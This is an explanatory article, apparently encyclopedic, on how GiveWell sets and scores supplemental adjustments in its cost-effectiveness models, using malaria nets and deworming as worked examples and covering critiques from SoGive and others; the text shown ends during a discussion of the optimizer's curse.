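# Supplemental intervention-level adjustments in GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models

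## What the adjustments are and how GiveWell sets them

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that searches for charities that do an unusual amount of good per dollar and directs donors' money to them. Its top charities work on health in poor countries, providing insecticide-treated mosquito nets, preventive malaria drugs, vitamin A supplements, and small payments to parents who bring infants for vaccination. For years GiveWell also recommended mass deworming of children. To compare such different programmes, it builds a cost-effectiveness analysis (CEA) for each one, a spreadsheet that estimates how much good the programme does per dollar. GiveWell (2026) calls these analyses the "single most important input" into its grant recommendations and their numbers "extremely rough".

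Some programmes mainly prevent deaths and others mainly raise incomes. GiveWell compares them using moral weights, in which doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1 unit of value. In GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), a review of the case for nets, averting the death of a child under five from malaria counts as 116 units, and averting the death of someone older counts as 73.

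GiveWell then compares a programme's units of value per dollar with the value of giving the same dollar in cash to a poor household, and reports the result as a multiple of cash. Until November 2025 the benchmark was the flagship programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money without conditions. New research then led GiveWell to rate that programme three to four times higher, and it switched to a fixed benchmark, the value of extra consumption to someone living on $2.15 a day. Both benchmarks are about 0.003 units of value per dollar, so an old "10x cash" and a new "10x our benchmark" mean nearly the same thing. Since May 2026 the bar for funding has been 6x.

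### Where the adjustments sit in the calculation

Each CEA has a core model, which calculates a few main outcomes explicitly. In GiveWell's December 2023 estimate for nets in Uganda, for example, a $1 million grant lets about 45,000 additional children under five sleep under nets, at $22.15 per child, and the nets protect them for about two years. Without nets, malaria and associated causes would kill 0.64% of these children a year, and sleeping under a net cuts that risk by 51%. The grant therefore averts just under 300 deaths of young children, at about $3,400 per death. Averting these deaths is enough to make the programme 10 times as good as cash, and it accounts for 59% of the benefits in the core model. The rest comes from deaths averted at older ages and from higher earnings later in life, which bring the core model's total to about 17 times cash.

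GiveWell adds 38% for benefits and downsides that the core model omits, then takes off 4% for doubts about the charity's delivery and about 32% because other funders might have paid for the nets anyway. With these rounded figures, 17 × 1.38 × 0.96 × 0.68 gives a little over 15, compared with GiveWell's own result of 15.5 times cash.

The supplemental intervention-level adjustments for nets in Uganda total 38%. "Intervention-level" means they concern the effects of nets, regardless of which charity distributes them.

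Unlike supplemental adjustments, validity adjustments correct effects that are already in the core model. GiveWell (2019) uses an internal validity adjustment when a published result may not reflect the intervention's true effect on the people studied, and an external validity adjustment when those people differ from the ones a charity reaches today. These corrections can be large, as with the earnings benefit of nets. Two studies of historical malaria eradication campaigns imply that each childhood case averted raises adult income by 2.15%. GiveWell cut that figure by 70% for doubts about the evidence and by a further 10% for external validity, which left 0.6%.

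Charity-level adjustments cover waste, weak monitoring and the risk that money is not used as intended. GiveWell (2022), for instance, raised one such deduction for the vitamin A charity Helen Keller International from 5% to 15%, because more children than it had assumed might already be getting the supplement elsewhere. Leverage and funging adjustments account for the chance that a charity's spending draws in money from governments and other donors (leverage) or lets them spend less (funging). For example, the Global Fund, a large international funder of malaria programmes, might fill a gap in funding for mosquito nets in Nigeria if GiveWell's donors did not. GiveWell raised its estimate of that chance from 20% to 35% in the same year.

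### From a guess to a percentage

GiveWell leaves some effects out of its core models mainly to keep the models "tractable", according to its *Guide to interpreting this analysis*, the explanatory tab of the adjustments spreadsheet. Other reasons apply to particular effects. In September 2018 GiveWell (2018) dropped the short-term health benefits of deworming from the core model because it thought its method for estimating them had too many problems, and the results changed by less than 3%. A GiveWell blog post attributes the omission of flow-through effects, a programme's indirect consequences, to uncertainty about how to account for them at all.

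An effect left out of the model still needs an estimate, because ignoring it amounts to guessing that it is zero. GiveWell starts with a rough best guess of the percentage by which the programme's cost-effectiveness would change if the effect were modelled explicitly. The guide sorts these guesses into bands, from "very low" (under 15%) to "very high" (over 50%), but the bands aren't used in the calculations that follow.

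Staff then score the effect on three criteria. The table paraphrases the guide.

| Points | Can it be objectively justified? | Ease of modeling | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not really | No reasonably accurate model is possible | No such score |
| 1 | A guess, though some answers are likelier than others; or non-experimental or very contradictory evidence | Unclear how to model it, and a lot of added complexity | Equally relevant to other CEAs, which leave it out |
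| 2 | An extrapolation from direct evidence; mixed evidence; or quasi-experimental studies | Clear method, but substantial added complexity | Other CEAs include it, but it is half as relevant to this programme; or they leave it out, but it is twice as relevant to this one |
| 3 | Strong direct evidence, such as a randomised trial in a similar setting; or an obvious effect | Clear and simple method | Other CEAs include it |

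The consistency criterion matters because GiveWell uses its CEAs to compare programmes, and crediting one programme with a benefit while ignoring the same benefit in another would bias the comparison. For example, GiveWell (2020) noticed that it was crediting every relevant charity except Helen Keller International for the chance that people invest part of their extra income, and it added the missing entry.

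Each point is worth a tenth of the guess:

weighted best guess = rough best guess × (justification + ease + consistency) ÷ 10

Under this rule, GiveWell gives a guess a weight between 10% and 90%, because consistency cannot score below 1 and no criterion can score above 3.

Two entries from 2022 show how much the weighting can change an adjustment. Both come from a table of more than 60 entries, which Sanjay Joshi of the charity analysts SoGive reproduced in full in a submission to GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work. GiveWell guessed that preventing stillbirths would add 10% to the value of nets. It gave the effect full marks on all three criteria, 9 points in total, and so used an adjustment of 9%. For deworming, it guessed that long-run benefits other than income would add 40%. That effect scored 0 for justification, 0 for ease of modelling and 1 for consistency, so GiveWell used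 an adjustment of only 4%.

Because GiveWell adds the three scores together, a point for ease of modelling counts as much as a point for evidence. This can produce odd rankings. In the same table, the malaria illness that nets prevent scores 3 for justification but only 2 for ease and 1 for consistency, so GiveWell counts 60% of its guess. Deaths averted by deworming score 1 for justification and 3 on each of the other criteria, so GiveWell counts 70%. The rule also shrinks harms in the same way as benefits, so a doubtful harm lowers a programme's estimated cost-effectiveness only slightly.

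The guesses and scores are judgements rather than measurements. When GiveWell reviewed them in November 2020, it cut its vitamin A guess for the value of less infectious illness from 35% to 15%, because it decided the effect was probably about as large as for the malaria programmes. It also raised the justification score for the vision benefits of vitamin A from 1 to 2, while noting that it had done no new research on the question. For some effects, GiveWell could not settle on a guess. The 2022 table has scores for the effect of nets on fertility but a question mark in place of the percentage, so there is no resulting adjustment.

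### Adding within a programme, multiplying between groups

GiveWell adds together the weighted best guesses within a programme and applies the sum to the core result as a single percentage. The evidence for this is indirect but hard to interpret any other way, and it comes from a mistake that GiveWell (2023) corrected in August 2023.

In some countries, funding for nets shortens the wait between distributions, say from four years to three, rather than reaching more people. In 2021, GiveWell added a deduction for this to its supplemental adjustments (GiveWell 2021). The deduction was 41% for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and later 30%. It did not belong there, because it scaled down the deaths averted and income gains that the core model had already calculated, while the adjustments listed alongside it accounted for additional effects. GiveWell concluded that this placement had inflated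 its estimates. It moved the deduction into the core model, which lowered cost-effectiveness by 1% to 16%, depending on the location.

The move changed the result because the entries are added; if they were multiplied, the order would not matter. Suppose a programme's other supplemental adjustments total +40% and the deduction for spacing is −30%. Adding them gives 1 + 0.40 − 0.30 = 1.10 times the core result. Applying the deduction to the core benefits first gives 0.70 × 1.40 = 0.98 times, which is 11% lower, well inside the range that GiveWell reported. The difference is slight when the entries are small. For example, +9% and −4% make 5% by addition and 4.6% by multiplication. It matters when one entry is large, or when an entry belongs in the core model.

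The groups of adjustments, by contrast, multiply one another, as the Uganda figures show. Until September 2020 GiveWell applied the leverage and funging adjustments first. It then moved them to the end, after the charity-level and intervention-level adjustments, mainly to make the cost per life saved easier to calculate. The order matters because the size of the leverage and funging adjustment depends on the programme's adjusted value, which GiveWell compares with the value of what other funders would have done with their money. In June 2023 GiveWell found that its model for the deworming charity Sightsavers used the unadjusted value in this calculation. Fixing the error raised the results by 1% to 3%.

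### From a list of omissions to part of the result

The adjustments began as a list that did not affect GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates. On 26 April 2018 GiveWell added a tab called "Inclusion/Exclusion" to its CEA, listing items it had considered counting. A rubric rated how easy each item would be to include and how much it might change the bottom line. Both ratings help in deciding what to model next, which probably explains why ease of modelling still raised an item's score years later, when GiveWell was using the scores to decide how much weight to give a guess.

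By the end of 2018 GiveWell was using such guesses, as "qualitative adjustments", to help divide its year-end money among charities, but the published CEA still left them out. A GiveWell blog post describes the same practice in a 2019 choice between two malaria programmes. In the published model, one was 8.5 times as cost-effective as cash transfers and the other 10 times, and GiveWell adjusted for factors "not formally modeled" before comparing them. As late as May 2019 GiveWell added the side effects of preventive malaria drugs to the tab as something the CEA did not count.

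The change came with the version of 25 November 2019. The index in GiveWell's *Notes on how to engage with our cost-effectiveness analysis* (2019) describes the Inclusion/Exclusion sheet as part of an "adjustment for excluded effects". The November version also introduced an error. GiveWell found a year later that it had been crediting two deworming charities with preventing other tropical diseases, using an entry it had created for two other charities that treat several diseases at once.

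GiveWell gave the "Supplemental intervention-level adjustments" sheet its present name on 24 March 2022, and renamed the old "downside adjustments" "supplemental charity-level adjustments". Before that update, GiveWell compared fully adjusted programmes with an unadjusted figure for GiveDirectly's cash transfers. It then began adjusting the cash figure too. In the table that Joshi reproduced, the intervention-level adjustments for cash add up to +6%, which by itself would lower every other programme's multiple by nearly 6%. Those adjustments no longer affect the multiples, because the November 2025 benchmark counts only the extra consumption from cash and leaves out any effect on health or mortality.

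In July 2024 GiveWell marked the *Guide to interpreting this analysis* as out of date and linked to a newer sheet, but it kept the adjustments. GiveWell has since given nets a separate workbook, whose *Guide to interpreting this cost-effectiveness analysis* lists the supplemental intervention-level adjustments, along with the moral weights, among the analyses used for several programmes. It is less clear whether staff still score each effect out of nine. The nets guide contains no rubric, and GiveWell's September 2026 account of its cost-effectiveness work does not describe one, so GiveWell may have replaced the 2022 method of scores and weightings.

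## Malaria nets: many small adjustments added to one estimate

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) buys insecticide-treated nets, which national malaria programmes hand out in mass campaigns. In 2022, GiveWell's list of supplemental adjustments for AMF had 13 entries. Ten had a fixed percentage, which Joshi's copy of the list gives before and after weighting.

| Effect | Rough best guess | Weighting | Percentage used |
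|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria illness | +15% | 60% | +9% |
| Short-term anaemia | +15% | 60% | +9% |
| Stillbirths prevented | +10% | 90% | +9% |
| Treatment costs averted | +10% | 60% | +6% |
| Insecticide resistance already present in the trials | +10% | 50% | +5% |
| Investment of extra income | +5% | 50% | +2.5% |
| Differences within countries | +3% | 80% | +2.4% |
| Other diseases prevented, such as dengue | +5% | 40% | +2% |
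| Differences in mosquito species | −5% | 40% | −2% |
| Reduced immunity to malaria | −10% | 40% | −4% |
| Total | +58% | | +38.9% |

The other three entries had no single value. One was for effects on fertility. The other two were deductions that varied by country, one for money that goes to lower-priority areas and one for bringing net campaigns closer together.

### The sum

The eight positive entries add up to 44.9% and the two negative ones take off 6%, which leaves 38.9%. A core result of 100 units of value therefore becomes 138.9. Multiplying the same entries gives a larger figure:

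1.09 × 1.09 × 1.09 × 1.06 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.024 × 1.02 × 0.98 × 0.96 ≈ 1.452

That is an increase of about 45%, and it would make nets look 4.5% more cost-effective than the sum does.

Addition suits most of the adjustments. If preventing stillbirths is worth 9 units for every 100 in the core model, it is still worth 9 units when nets also prevent anaemia. But the entries for mosquito species, resistance in the trials and differences within countries seem to correct the core model's estimate of how well nets work where AMF sends them, rather than add extra benefits, so they ought to multiply everything else. Multiplying gives 1.054 × 1.335, or about +41%, which is close to the simple sum.

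### Illness, anaemia and treatment costs

Three of the entries describe consequences of the same infection. A child with malaria feels ill, may become anaemic because the parasite destroys red blood cells, and may need treatment that the family or a clinic has to pay for. Together these entries account for 24 of the 38.9 percentage points.

Adding the three entries is correct if each covers something the others leave out, for example if "illness" means only the experience of fever and "treatment costs" means only money. The list doesn't define them precisely enough to tell. In the worst case, the illness entry already covers the other two, and the total should be 23.9% rather than 38.9%. That would lower the estimate for nets by about 11%.

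The anaemia adjustment may also overlap with the later-life earnings benefits in the core model. When GiveWell estimated these benefits for vitamin A in 2020, it compared the evidence on anaemia, growth and cognition with the evidence for preventive malaria drugs. GiveWell presumably labels the anaemia entry "short-term" to separate immediate effects from later ones.

GiveWell later built a model for only one of the three items, treatment costs. Work on chlorinating drinking water prompted it. Evidence Action, a charity that runs chlorination programmes, supplied evidence that the savings from averted illness could be substantial. GiveWell wanted to count such savings the same way for every health programme, so it needed a method simple enough to apply to all of them.

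GiveWell settled on a single figure of 0.43 units of value for each disability-adjusted life year (DALY) that a programme averts. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. GiveWell derived the figure from a fuller model of malaria costs in AMF's countries, which includes household and health-system spending and the income that patients and their carers lose. Staff can multiply the figure by anything from 0.33 to 3 for conditions that clearly differ from malaria, such as drowning, which kills quickly and leaves little to treat.

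In June 2023, GiveWell (2023) used this work to raise the treatment-cost adjustment from 6% to 20% for nets, preventive malaria drugs, vitamin A and vaccination payments. This increased the programs' estimated cost-effectiveness by roughly 5% to 15%. The original rough best guess of 10% was already too low, judging by the new figure, and the weighting had moved it further away.

The 20% is still a rough figure, reasonable as an average for malaria programmes but a poor guide to which country should get the next grant. For the preventive malaria drugs that the charity Malaria Consortium distributes, the simple method gives a total only 8% above the fuller model's. But across AMF's locations, the simple and full models correlate with an R² of only 0.05, so the single figure captures almost none of the variation from place to place.

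The model also makes the overlap question more important. In GiveWell's data, lost income makes up about 72% of what malaria costs a household. If staff meant the 9% for illness to include lost working days, GiveWell has counted those days twice since June 2023.

The 38% adjustment for Uganda in December 2023 is close to the 2022 total, but its components must be different. The change to treatment costs alone adds 14 percentage points, so cuts or deductions elsewhere must have offset nearly all of that increase.

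### A percentage of what?

Each adjustment is a percentage of the core result, which is mostly the value of deaths averted. Changing the moral weight on a death therefore also changes the estimated value of preventing illness, even though the nets prevent the same number of fevers.

This problem came up in an online exchange with the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that compares charities by their effect on people's wellbeing. The institute had already questioned several of GiveWell's inputs. Its *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* challenges the assumption that extra income accounts for 34% of the total effects of nets. The institute had also estimated the value of nets under different views of death, including the Epicurean view that death is not bad for the person who dies. A reader asked how much value the institute gave to reduced illness under that view.

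The institute replied that its figures included illness implicitly, because it had kept GiveWell's 9% adjustment. It had left all the supplemental, charity-level and funging adjustments unchanged because it expected reworking them to raise many more problems.

These numbers are invented to show what goes wrong. Suppose a programme produces 70 units of value from deaths averted and 30 from income. Preventing illness is worth another 9 units, entered as a 9% adjustment.

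| Moral weight on a death | Deaths averted | Income | Illness, as 9% of the core result | Illness, held at its original value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Doubled | 140 | 30 | 15.3 | 9 |
| Halved | 35 | 30 | 5.85 | 9 |
| Zero | 0 | 30 | 2.7 | 9 |

In the last row, the programme should be worth 39 units, but the percentage method gives 32.7. The error could be large for real nets too. In GiveWell's December 2023 estimate for Uganda, deaths averted make up 68% of the core benefits, so setting their value to zero would also remove 68% of the credit for illness.

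The adjustment for illness can be fixed by converting the percentage into units of value before changing any moral weights, but that isn't right for every entry. The correction for mosquito species should scale deaths and income alike, whatever their moral weights. The value of preventing a stillbirth might well change along with the value of preventing a child's death, but there's no reason for it to depend on the value of income. Anyone who changes the moral weights has to decide what each percentage in the list should be a percentage of, so the institute's reluctance is understandable.

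GiveWell has the same problem when it changes its own moral weights. In November 2020, it adopted a new set and dropped a supplemental adjustment for Malaria Consortium that it had calculated from its moral weights and had not updated since 2018. The adjustment changed the result by less than 1%, so leaving it outdated had little effect.

### Making programmes match

GiveWell set some of these percentages by comparing programmes. In 2020, for example, it lowered its guess for illness in the vitamin A model to match the malaria programmes. By 2022, its rough best guesses for nets, preventive malaria drugs and vitamin A were all 15% for illness, 15% for anaemia and 10% for treatment costs.

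Matching entries have little effect on how these three programmes rank against one another, and mainly raise all three relative to cash and to programmes without such entries. The vitamin A cut did affect the ranking, because it removed an advantage vitamin A had over the other two. At the 40% weighting in the 2022 list, the old guess of 35% would have added 14% to vitamin A's value, while the new guess of 15% added 6%. The malaria programmes got 9% from the same 15% guess because GiveWell scored their illness entry higher for justification and ease of modelling.

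But if one programme averts twice as many deaths per dollar as another, applying the same percentage adjustment for illness to both implies that the first also prevents about twice as much illness per dollar. That is plausible for nets and preventive malaria drugs, since both prevent cases of the same disease. It's a weaker assumption for vitamin A, which works against other illnesses, where the ratio of deaths to days of sickness may be different.

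### Moving an adjustment into the model

GiveWell has removed some adjustments from the list because it found a way to calculate them in the core model. In 2020, it removed an adjustment for differences between types of net, after it began using the brands that AMF buys to estimate how long nets last.

The adjustment for the spacing of campaigns took much longer to settle. The core model compares a new net with no new net. When funding only brings a campaign forward, many people still have an old net that protects them somewhat, so the new one adds less. GiveWell calculated the deduction by estimating how fast nets wear out and how many extra years of protection an earlier campaign would provide.

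| Location and date of estimate | Months between campaigns, without and with funding | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2021 | 45 and 36 | 35% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), 2021 | 39 and 30 | 41% |
| South Sudan, January 2023 | 45 and 35 | 37% |
| DRC, June 2023 | 42 and 33 | 30% |

The two estimates for the DRC show how sensitive the calculation was. Funding brought campaigns forward by nine months in both, but the deduction fell from 41% to 30% when both intervals became three months longer, probably because the old nets would have been more worn by the time the new ones arrived. GiveWell also copied the first set of values into its CEA incorrectly and fixed the error two months later.

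Moving the deduction into the core model in August 2023 didn't make the calculation easier to understand. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024), which reports on a staff review of weaknesses in its own research, describes the spacing adjustment as "hard to follow" and says it behaves in "counterintuitive ways". GiveWell has since replaced the separate calculations with a flat 33% wherever funding brings a campaign forward by about a year, according to its *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (December 2025).

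Using a flat rate of 33% changes the core benefits only slightly. They are about 6% higher than with a rate of 37% and about 4% lower than with a rate of 30%. The earlier calculation had changed by more than that between two estimates for the same country.

### Too complex and still incomplete

The review found that the main nets CEA had grown to 225 lines and relied on nine additional tabs. GiveWell concluded that its models had become hard to understand and criticise, and that the complexity had led to at least two errors. In one, a model of preventive malaria drugs in Uganda, staff added the cost of an extra monthly round of drugs but forgot to add the protection it gave, so they estimated 8.8 times cash instead of about 10.3.

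GiveWell now publishes summaries of 15 to 25 lines alongside the full models. In the summary for nets in Uganda, all the supplemental adjustments are combined into a single line, 38%. Staff put the 25th to 75th percentile range for that line at 26% to 51%, which moves the final result only between 14 and 17 times cash. Their range for the malaria death rate moves the result between 8 and 21, and their range for the chance of displacing other funders moves it between 10 and 20.

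Those ranges are subjective, but they support keeping the small effects as rough percentages and spending research time on deaths and funding. However, readers of the summary can't see whether two entries overlap, and the full model is not much simpler than before. In December 2025, GiveWell rated its progress on simplicity at 5 out of 10 and said it had made no major changes to the nets model.

The same review also found factors that GiveWell had missed. The most important one for nets was not on the list of supplemental adjustments. Based on trials from the 1980s and 1990s, GiveWell had assumed that only 5% to 10% of people would get nets without campaigns. It now estimates that 23% to 29% of young children in four countries would use nets from other sources, such as clinics. That change lowered estimated cost-effectiveness by 20% to 25%, far more than any single entry in the 2022 table.

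GiveWell deliberately omits other effects, such as the overlap between nets and vaccines, clean water and other health programmes, which may save some of the same children. It already adjusts for other malaria programmes, but it estimates that programmes which prevent malaria deaths indirectly each lower the value of nets by about 5%, and might together lower it by up to 20%. It doesn't recommend modelling this overlap, because the estimate is very uncertain and would barely change how health programmes rank against one another, though it says the effect could matter more when comparing them with programmes that raise incomes. The 2022 list did include a smaller adjustment, a 2% gain from preventing dengue and similar diseases.

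GiveWell also leaves out effects that it expects to be very small or doesn't know how to interpret. One is the use of nets for fishing, which a 2015 *New York Times* article described in communities short of food. GiveWell thinks the practice is unlikely to be widespread and is a much smaller problem than a lack of nets. It cites AMF surveys that generally found usage rates of 60% to 80%. The core model assumes that people use only 63% of delivered nets, so it already accounts for the protection lost when nets are used for something else, but it doesn't count damage to fish stocks or waterways. David McGuire of the Innovative Vector Control Consortium, an outside reviewer, also raised concerns about plastic waste. GiveWell published his point but had not considered it in detail.

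### What the nets model includes now

The current workbook has separate sheets for how much protection nets provide, how much malaria there would be without them, insecticide resistance, and other funders' responses. It also uses analyses of nets from clinics, deaths that malaria vaccines will avert, and the loss of piperonyl butoxide, a chemical that helps nets work against resistant mosquitoes. It still uses the supplemental adjustments.

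Estimates of how long nets last have come down. For a December 2024 grant covering Chad, the DRC, Nigeria and Zambia, GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* gives 1.2 to 1.6 years of effective coverage, compared with the two years GiveWell assumed for Uganda a year earlier. But GiveWell's July 2026 grant page, *Malaria Consortium*, puts net campaigns at 9 to 23 times the benchmark, the same overall range as in December 2023. If the adjustments in the least cost-effective location are similar to Uganda's 38%, removing them all would lower its estimate from 9 to about 6.5 times the benchmark, just above the current funding bar of 6.

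## Deworming: how the method treats uncertain harms

Mass deworming programmes give cheap pills to all the children in a school or community without testing them for worms. GiveWell's case for these programmes depends mainly on one trial in Kenya, by the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer, in which children who got the pills earned more as adults. GiveWell counts only 13% of the measured gain, because no other study has replicated it and it seems implausibly large. This discount applies to a benefit that the core model already counts, whereas the supplemental adjustments cover effects the model leaves out. In 2022 they included five deductions.

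| Deduction | Rough best guess | Weighting | Percentage used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deworming that would happen anyway | −35% | 40% | −14% |
| Drug-resistant worms | −10% | 40% | −4% |
| Effects on the wider economy | −10% | 30% | −3% |
| More diseases of affluence | −5% | 50% | −2.5% |
| Money going to lower-priority areas | −5% | 50% | −2.5% |
| Total | −65% | | −26% |

The largest entry is for children who would have taken deworming pills anyway, because their families bought them or another charity handed them out. Joshi (2022), in *GiveWell’s approach to supplementary adjustments uses questionable priors*, used this entry to criticise the whole method. Joshi agrees with GiveWell that doing good is difficult and that an unproven benefit should count for less. But GiveWell's rule shrinks harms too, so a harm it knows little about lowers a programme's estimated value less than one it understands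 well. GiveWell guessed that outside deworming lowers a programme's value by 35%, gave the guess 4 points out of 9, and so deducted only 14%.

### The missing prior

Shrinking a guess makes sense if the guess is a noisy reading of the truth and there is some other reason to expect a particular size. The usual way to combine the two is a weighted average:

percentage used = w × guess + (1 − w) × prior

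Here w is the weighting, and the prior is what one would expect before seeing the evidence for this particular effect. GiveWell's formula has only the first term, which amounts to setting the prior at zero. The table uses GiveWell's guess and weighting for outside deworming, with some invented priors.

| Prior | Deduction | Change in estimated cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (GiveWell's rule) | −14% | none |
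| −10% | −20% | −6% |
| −20% | −26% | −11% |
| −35% | −35% | −20% |

The last column is for a charity that treats only worms, whose supplemental adjustments totalled +7.3% in 2022. Because the prior is zero, being less certain about a harm also raises the cost-effectiveness estimate. If GiveWell had scored the same guess low enough to reduce its weighting to 10%, the deduction would have been 3.5%, and the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness would have been almost 10% higher.

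The rule doesn't favour deworming overall, though. GiveWell's guesses for the benefits of such a charity added up to 92%, and the weightings cut them to 33.3%. Without any weightings, the supplemental total would have been +27% instead of +7.3%, mostly because GiveWell counts only a tenth of its 40% guess for long-run benefits other than income. Joshi's point is about individual harms and would matter most for a programme with large uncertain harms and well-documented benefits.

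### When zero is a fair starting point

Zero is a reasonable prior for an effect that could go either way. Workers who are healthier because of deworming might compete with their neighbours for jobs, or they might spend more and raise their neighbours' incomes. Without evidence, there's little reason to expect one more than the other.

GiveWell has defended a prior of this kind for another possible problem with deworming. The Happier Lives Institute had pointed out that the income gains in the Kenyan trial seemed to fade. The measured effect on the logarithm of earnings was 0.234 about ten years after treatment, 0.069 after fifteen and 0.039 after twenty. In GiveWell's 2023 response, *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, Cohen started from the assumption that such gains stay constant and checked it against ten long-running studies of other childhood interventions and conditions.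 Three studies suggested that effects shrink over time, two suggested that they grow, and five had mixed results.

Cohen then gave 50% weight to the possibility that the decline was real. The lifetime income gain, in the model's units, was 0.115 with constant effects and 0.093 with decline, about 19% less. Half of that gives a deduction of about 10%. The supplemental adjustments use the same arithmetic, but here readers can see the prior and argue with it. Cohen warned that a prior of decay would have produced a larger deduction. One of the critics replied that the literature review was brief and that further research would probably change its result.

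Existing evidence counts against setting the adjustment for outside deworming at zero. GiveWell's note on the entry cites three studies that found "relatively high rates" of outside deworming. Joshi writes that a prior of zero means assuming people would never get pills without a programme. That is slightly too strong, because some children in the Kenyan trial also got pills elsewhere, so zero means that outside deworming is no more common now than it was in the trial. But SoGive puts the rate in the trial at only 5%, so this correction barely strengthens GiveWell's case for zero.

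Drug resistance is a harder case. Handing out more pills can hardly make worms less resistant, so the expected effect must be harmful, even if resistance never appears in most scenarios. The prior should therefore be below zero, but this reasoning doesn't establish how far below. If the chance of resistance is small or its consequences are minor, −4% could even be too large a reduction.

### What the scores measure

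The weighting has its own problem. If true effects and errors in guesses both follow a bell curve, there is a formula for the best weighting:

w = V ÷ (V + E)

V is the variance of the true effects one might expect, and E is the variance of the error in the guess. A 40% weighting is correct if E is 1.5 times V. Neither quantity depends directly on how many rows a calculation would add to a spreadsheet, or on whether GiveWell counts the same effect for other charities.

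"Can it be objectively justified?" is a rough measure of error. "Ease of modeling" may be one too, since an effect that nobody knows how to model is probably also hard to guess, but it also measures complexity. Outside deworming scored 1 for ease. A clear and simple method would have raised the score to 3, the weighting to 60% and the deduction to 21%, even if nobody had learned anything new about how many children buy pills. The score also depends on who is doing the modeling. GiveWell gave drug resistance 1 for ease, meaning that it wasn't clear how to model it, but SoGive's *Mass Deworming Intervention Report* (2022) includes a model of it.

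The "consistency" score is meant to keep comparisons fair. GiveWell could do this by including a shared effect for every programme or for none, but a low score includes only part of the effect. The score also doesn't measure the effect's size.

Even the score for evidence can be hard to defend. The 2022 list gives the effect of deworming on anaemia a guess of 15% and full marks for justification, the same as for nets. Yet GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* (2024), a page about a grant to one of the largest deworming programmes, calls the evidence that deworming improves short-term general health "thin", citing haemoglobin, the usual measure of anaemia, as an example of general health. GiveWell may have changed its mind after 2022, or it may have copied the entry from the malaria programmes without checking that the evidence was as good. GiveWell acknowledges in *How we work 3*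 that its analyses "necessarily involve subjective judgments".

### SoGive's own estimate

Joshi didn't suggest a better prior for interventions other than deworming. Finding one would take much the same research as estimating the effect, so SoGive built a small model of the effect instead.

SoGive started with a report on Deworm the World's programme in Kenya, which put the share of children treated outside the programme in six months at 20%. That becomes 36% over a year, if getting pills in one half of the year doesn't change a child's chance of getting them in the other. SoGive then subtracted the original trial's figure of 5%, leaving 31%.

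A pill from elsewhere doesn't make the programme's pill useless, because children catch worms again. SoGive used estimates of how far each kind of worm returns within six months: 68% for roundworm, 67% for whipworm, 55% for hookworm and 9.8% for schistosomes, the worms that cause schistosomiasis. The average is 50%. Some outside pills are also of poor quality. SoGive assumed that 90% are generics, that 46% of generics pass laboratory tests and that the rest work half as well as they should, so the average outside pill is about 76% as effective as a good one. Multiplying these figures gives the deduction:

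0.31 × 0.50 × 0.757 ≈ 11.7%

Using 11.7% instead of GiveWell's 14% raised the estimates for the four deworming charities by 1% or 2%. The SCI Foundation's estimate rose from 13.5 to 13.8 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers.

Joshi attributes this agreement to chance, because the two methods are so different and several of SoGive's inputs are also judgments. The share of generics and the effectiveness of substandard pills are guesses, and the 20% comes from a single report. Changing one input at a time changes the result a lot.

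| Change to SoGive's inputs | Deduction |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7% |
| 10% of children treated elsewhere in six months | 5.3% |
| 40% of children treated elsewhere in six months | 22.3% |
| Substandard pills have no effect | 8.0% |
| All outside pills work fully | 15.5% |
| All worms return as slowly as schistosomes | 21.2% |

Joshi considered using the schistosome figure alone and thought the change would not be "very dramatic". It would nearly double the deduction but lower the programme's overall estimate by only about 9%.

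The model does little to support the criticism it accompanies. None of these variations comes close to GiveWell's original guess of 35%, and most are nearer to its discounted figure. GiveWell said little about where the 35% came from. It is close to SoGive's 36% for children treated elsewhere in a year, so perhaps GiveWell's staff had a rate like that in mind and made no allowance for reinfection or weak pills. In that case, the weighting happened to make up for both omissions. Coincidences are easy to find with numbers this rough. For example, weighting the guess by its justification score alone, 1 out of 3, also gives 11.7%.

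### Round numbers and misplaced entries

Joshi counted 18 negative entries in GiveWell's full list for all its programmes. Nine were exactly −10%, two were larger, and seven were smaller, including five at −5%. The entries at −10% include weaker immunity to malaria, drug-resistant worms, inflation and changes in exchange rates. Such different things are unlikely to all have the same effect. GiveWell's staff were probably using −10% to mean "noticeable, but not huge", and multiplying that by 40% to get −4% makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

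Joshi recommended starting with the two largest guesses, the −35% for deworming and a −25% entry for New Incentives, a charity that pays parents to have their infants vaccinated. That is sensible, but GiveWell's changelogs show that its bookkeeping could matter as much as better modelling.

When GiveWell took the short-term health benefits of deworming out of the core model in 2018, the estimates for four charities fell by 2.1% to 2.6%. The 2022 list has an entry for "direct health effects" with a guess of 2%, close to the benefit's value in the core model. If this is the same benefit, moving it out of the core model reduced its value by more than half, because the 40% weighting cut the 2% to 0.8%. A harm moved in the same way would shrink by the same proportion, which would make the programme look better.

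Until November 2020, GiveWell mistakenly gave Deworm the World and the SCI Foundation credit for preventing other tropical diseases. In the 2022 list, that credit was 14%. At that size, the mistake would raise a charity's estimate by about 13%, several times the effect of replacing GiveWell's guess about outside deworming with SoGive's model.

### GiveWell's case for sceptical adjustments

GiveWell commented "Thanks for your entry!" under Joshi's post the day it appeared, but doesn't seem to have published a direct reply to the argument about harms. In December 2023, it published *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, in which it responded to other entrants.

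Noah Haber, one of the contest's winners, had argued that GiveWell was subject to the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest of several noisy estimates to be an overestimate. Suppose ten programmes are all really 8 times as good as cash, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will be about 11 on average. Haber wanted GiveWell to give each uncertain input a range, simulate the results and choose programmes by a cautious figure, such as the 20th percentile.

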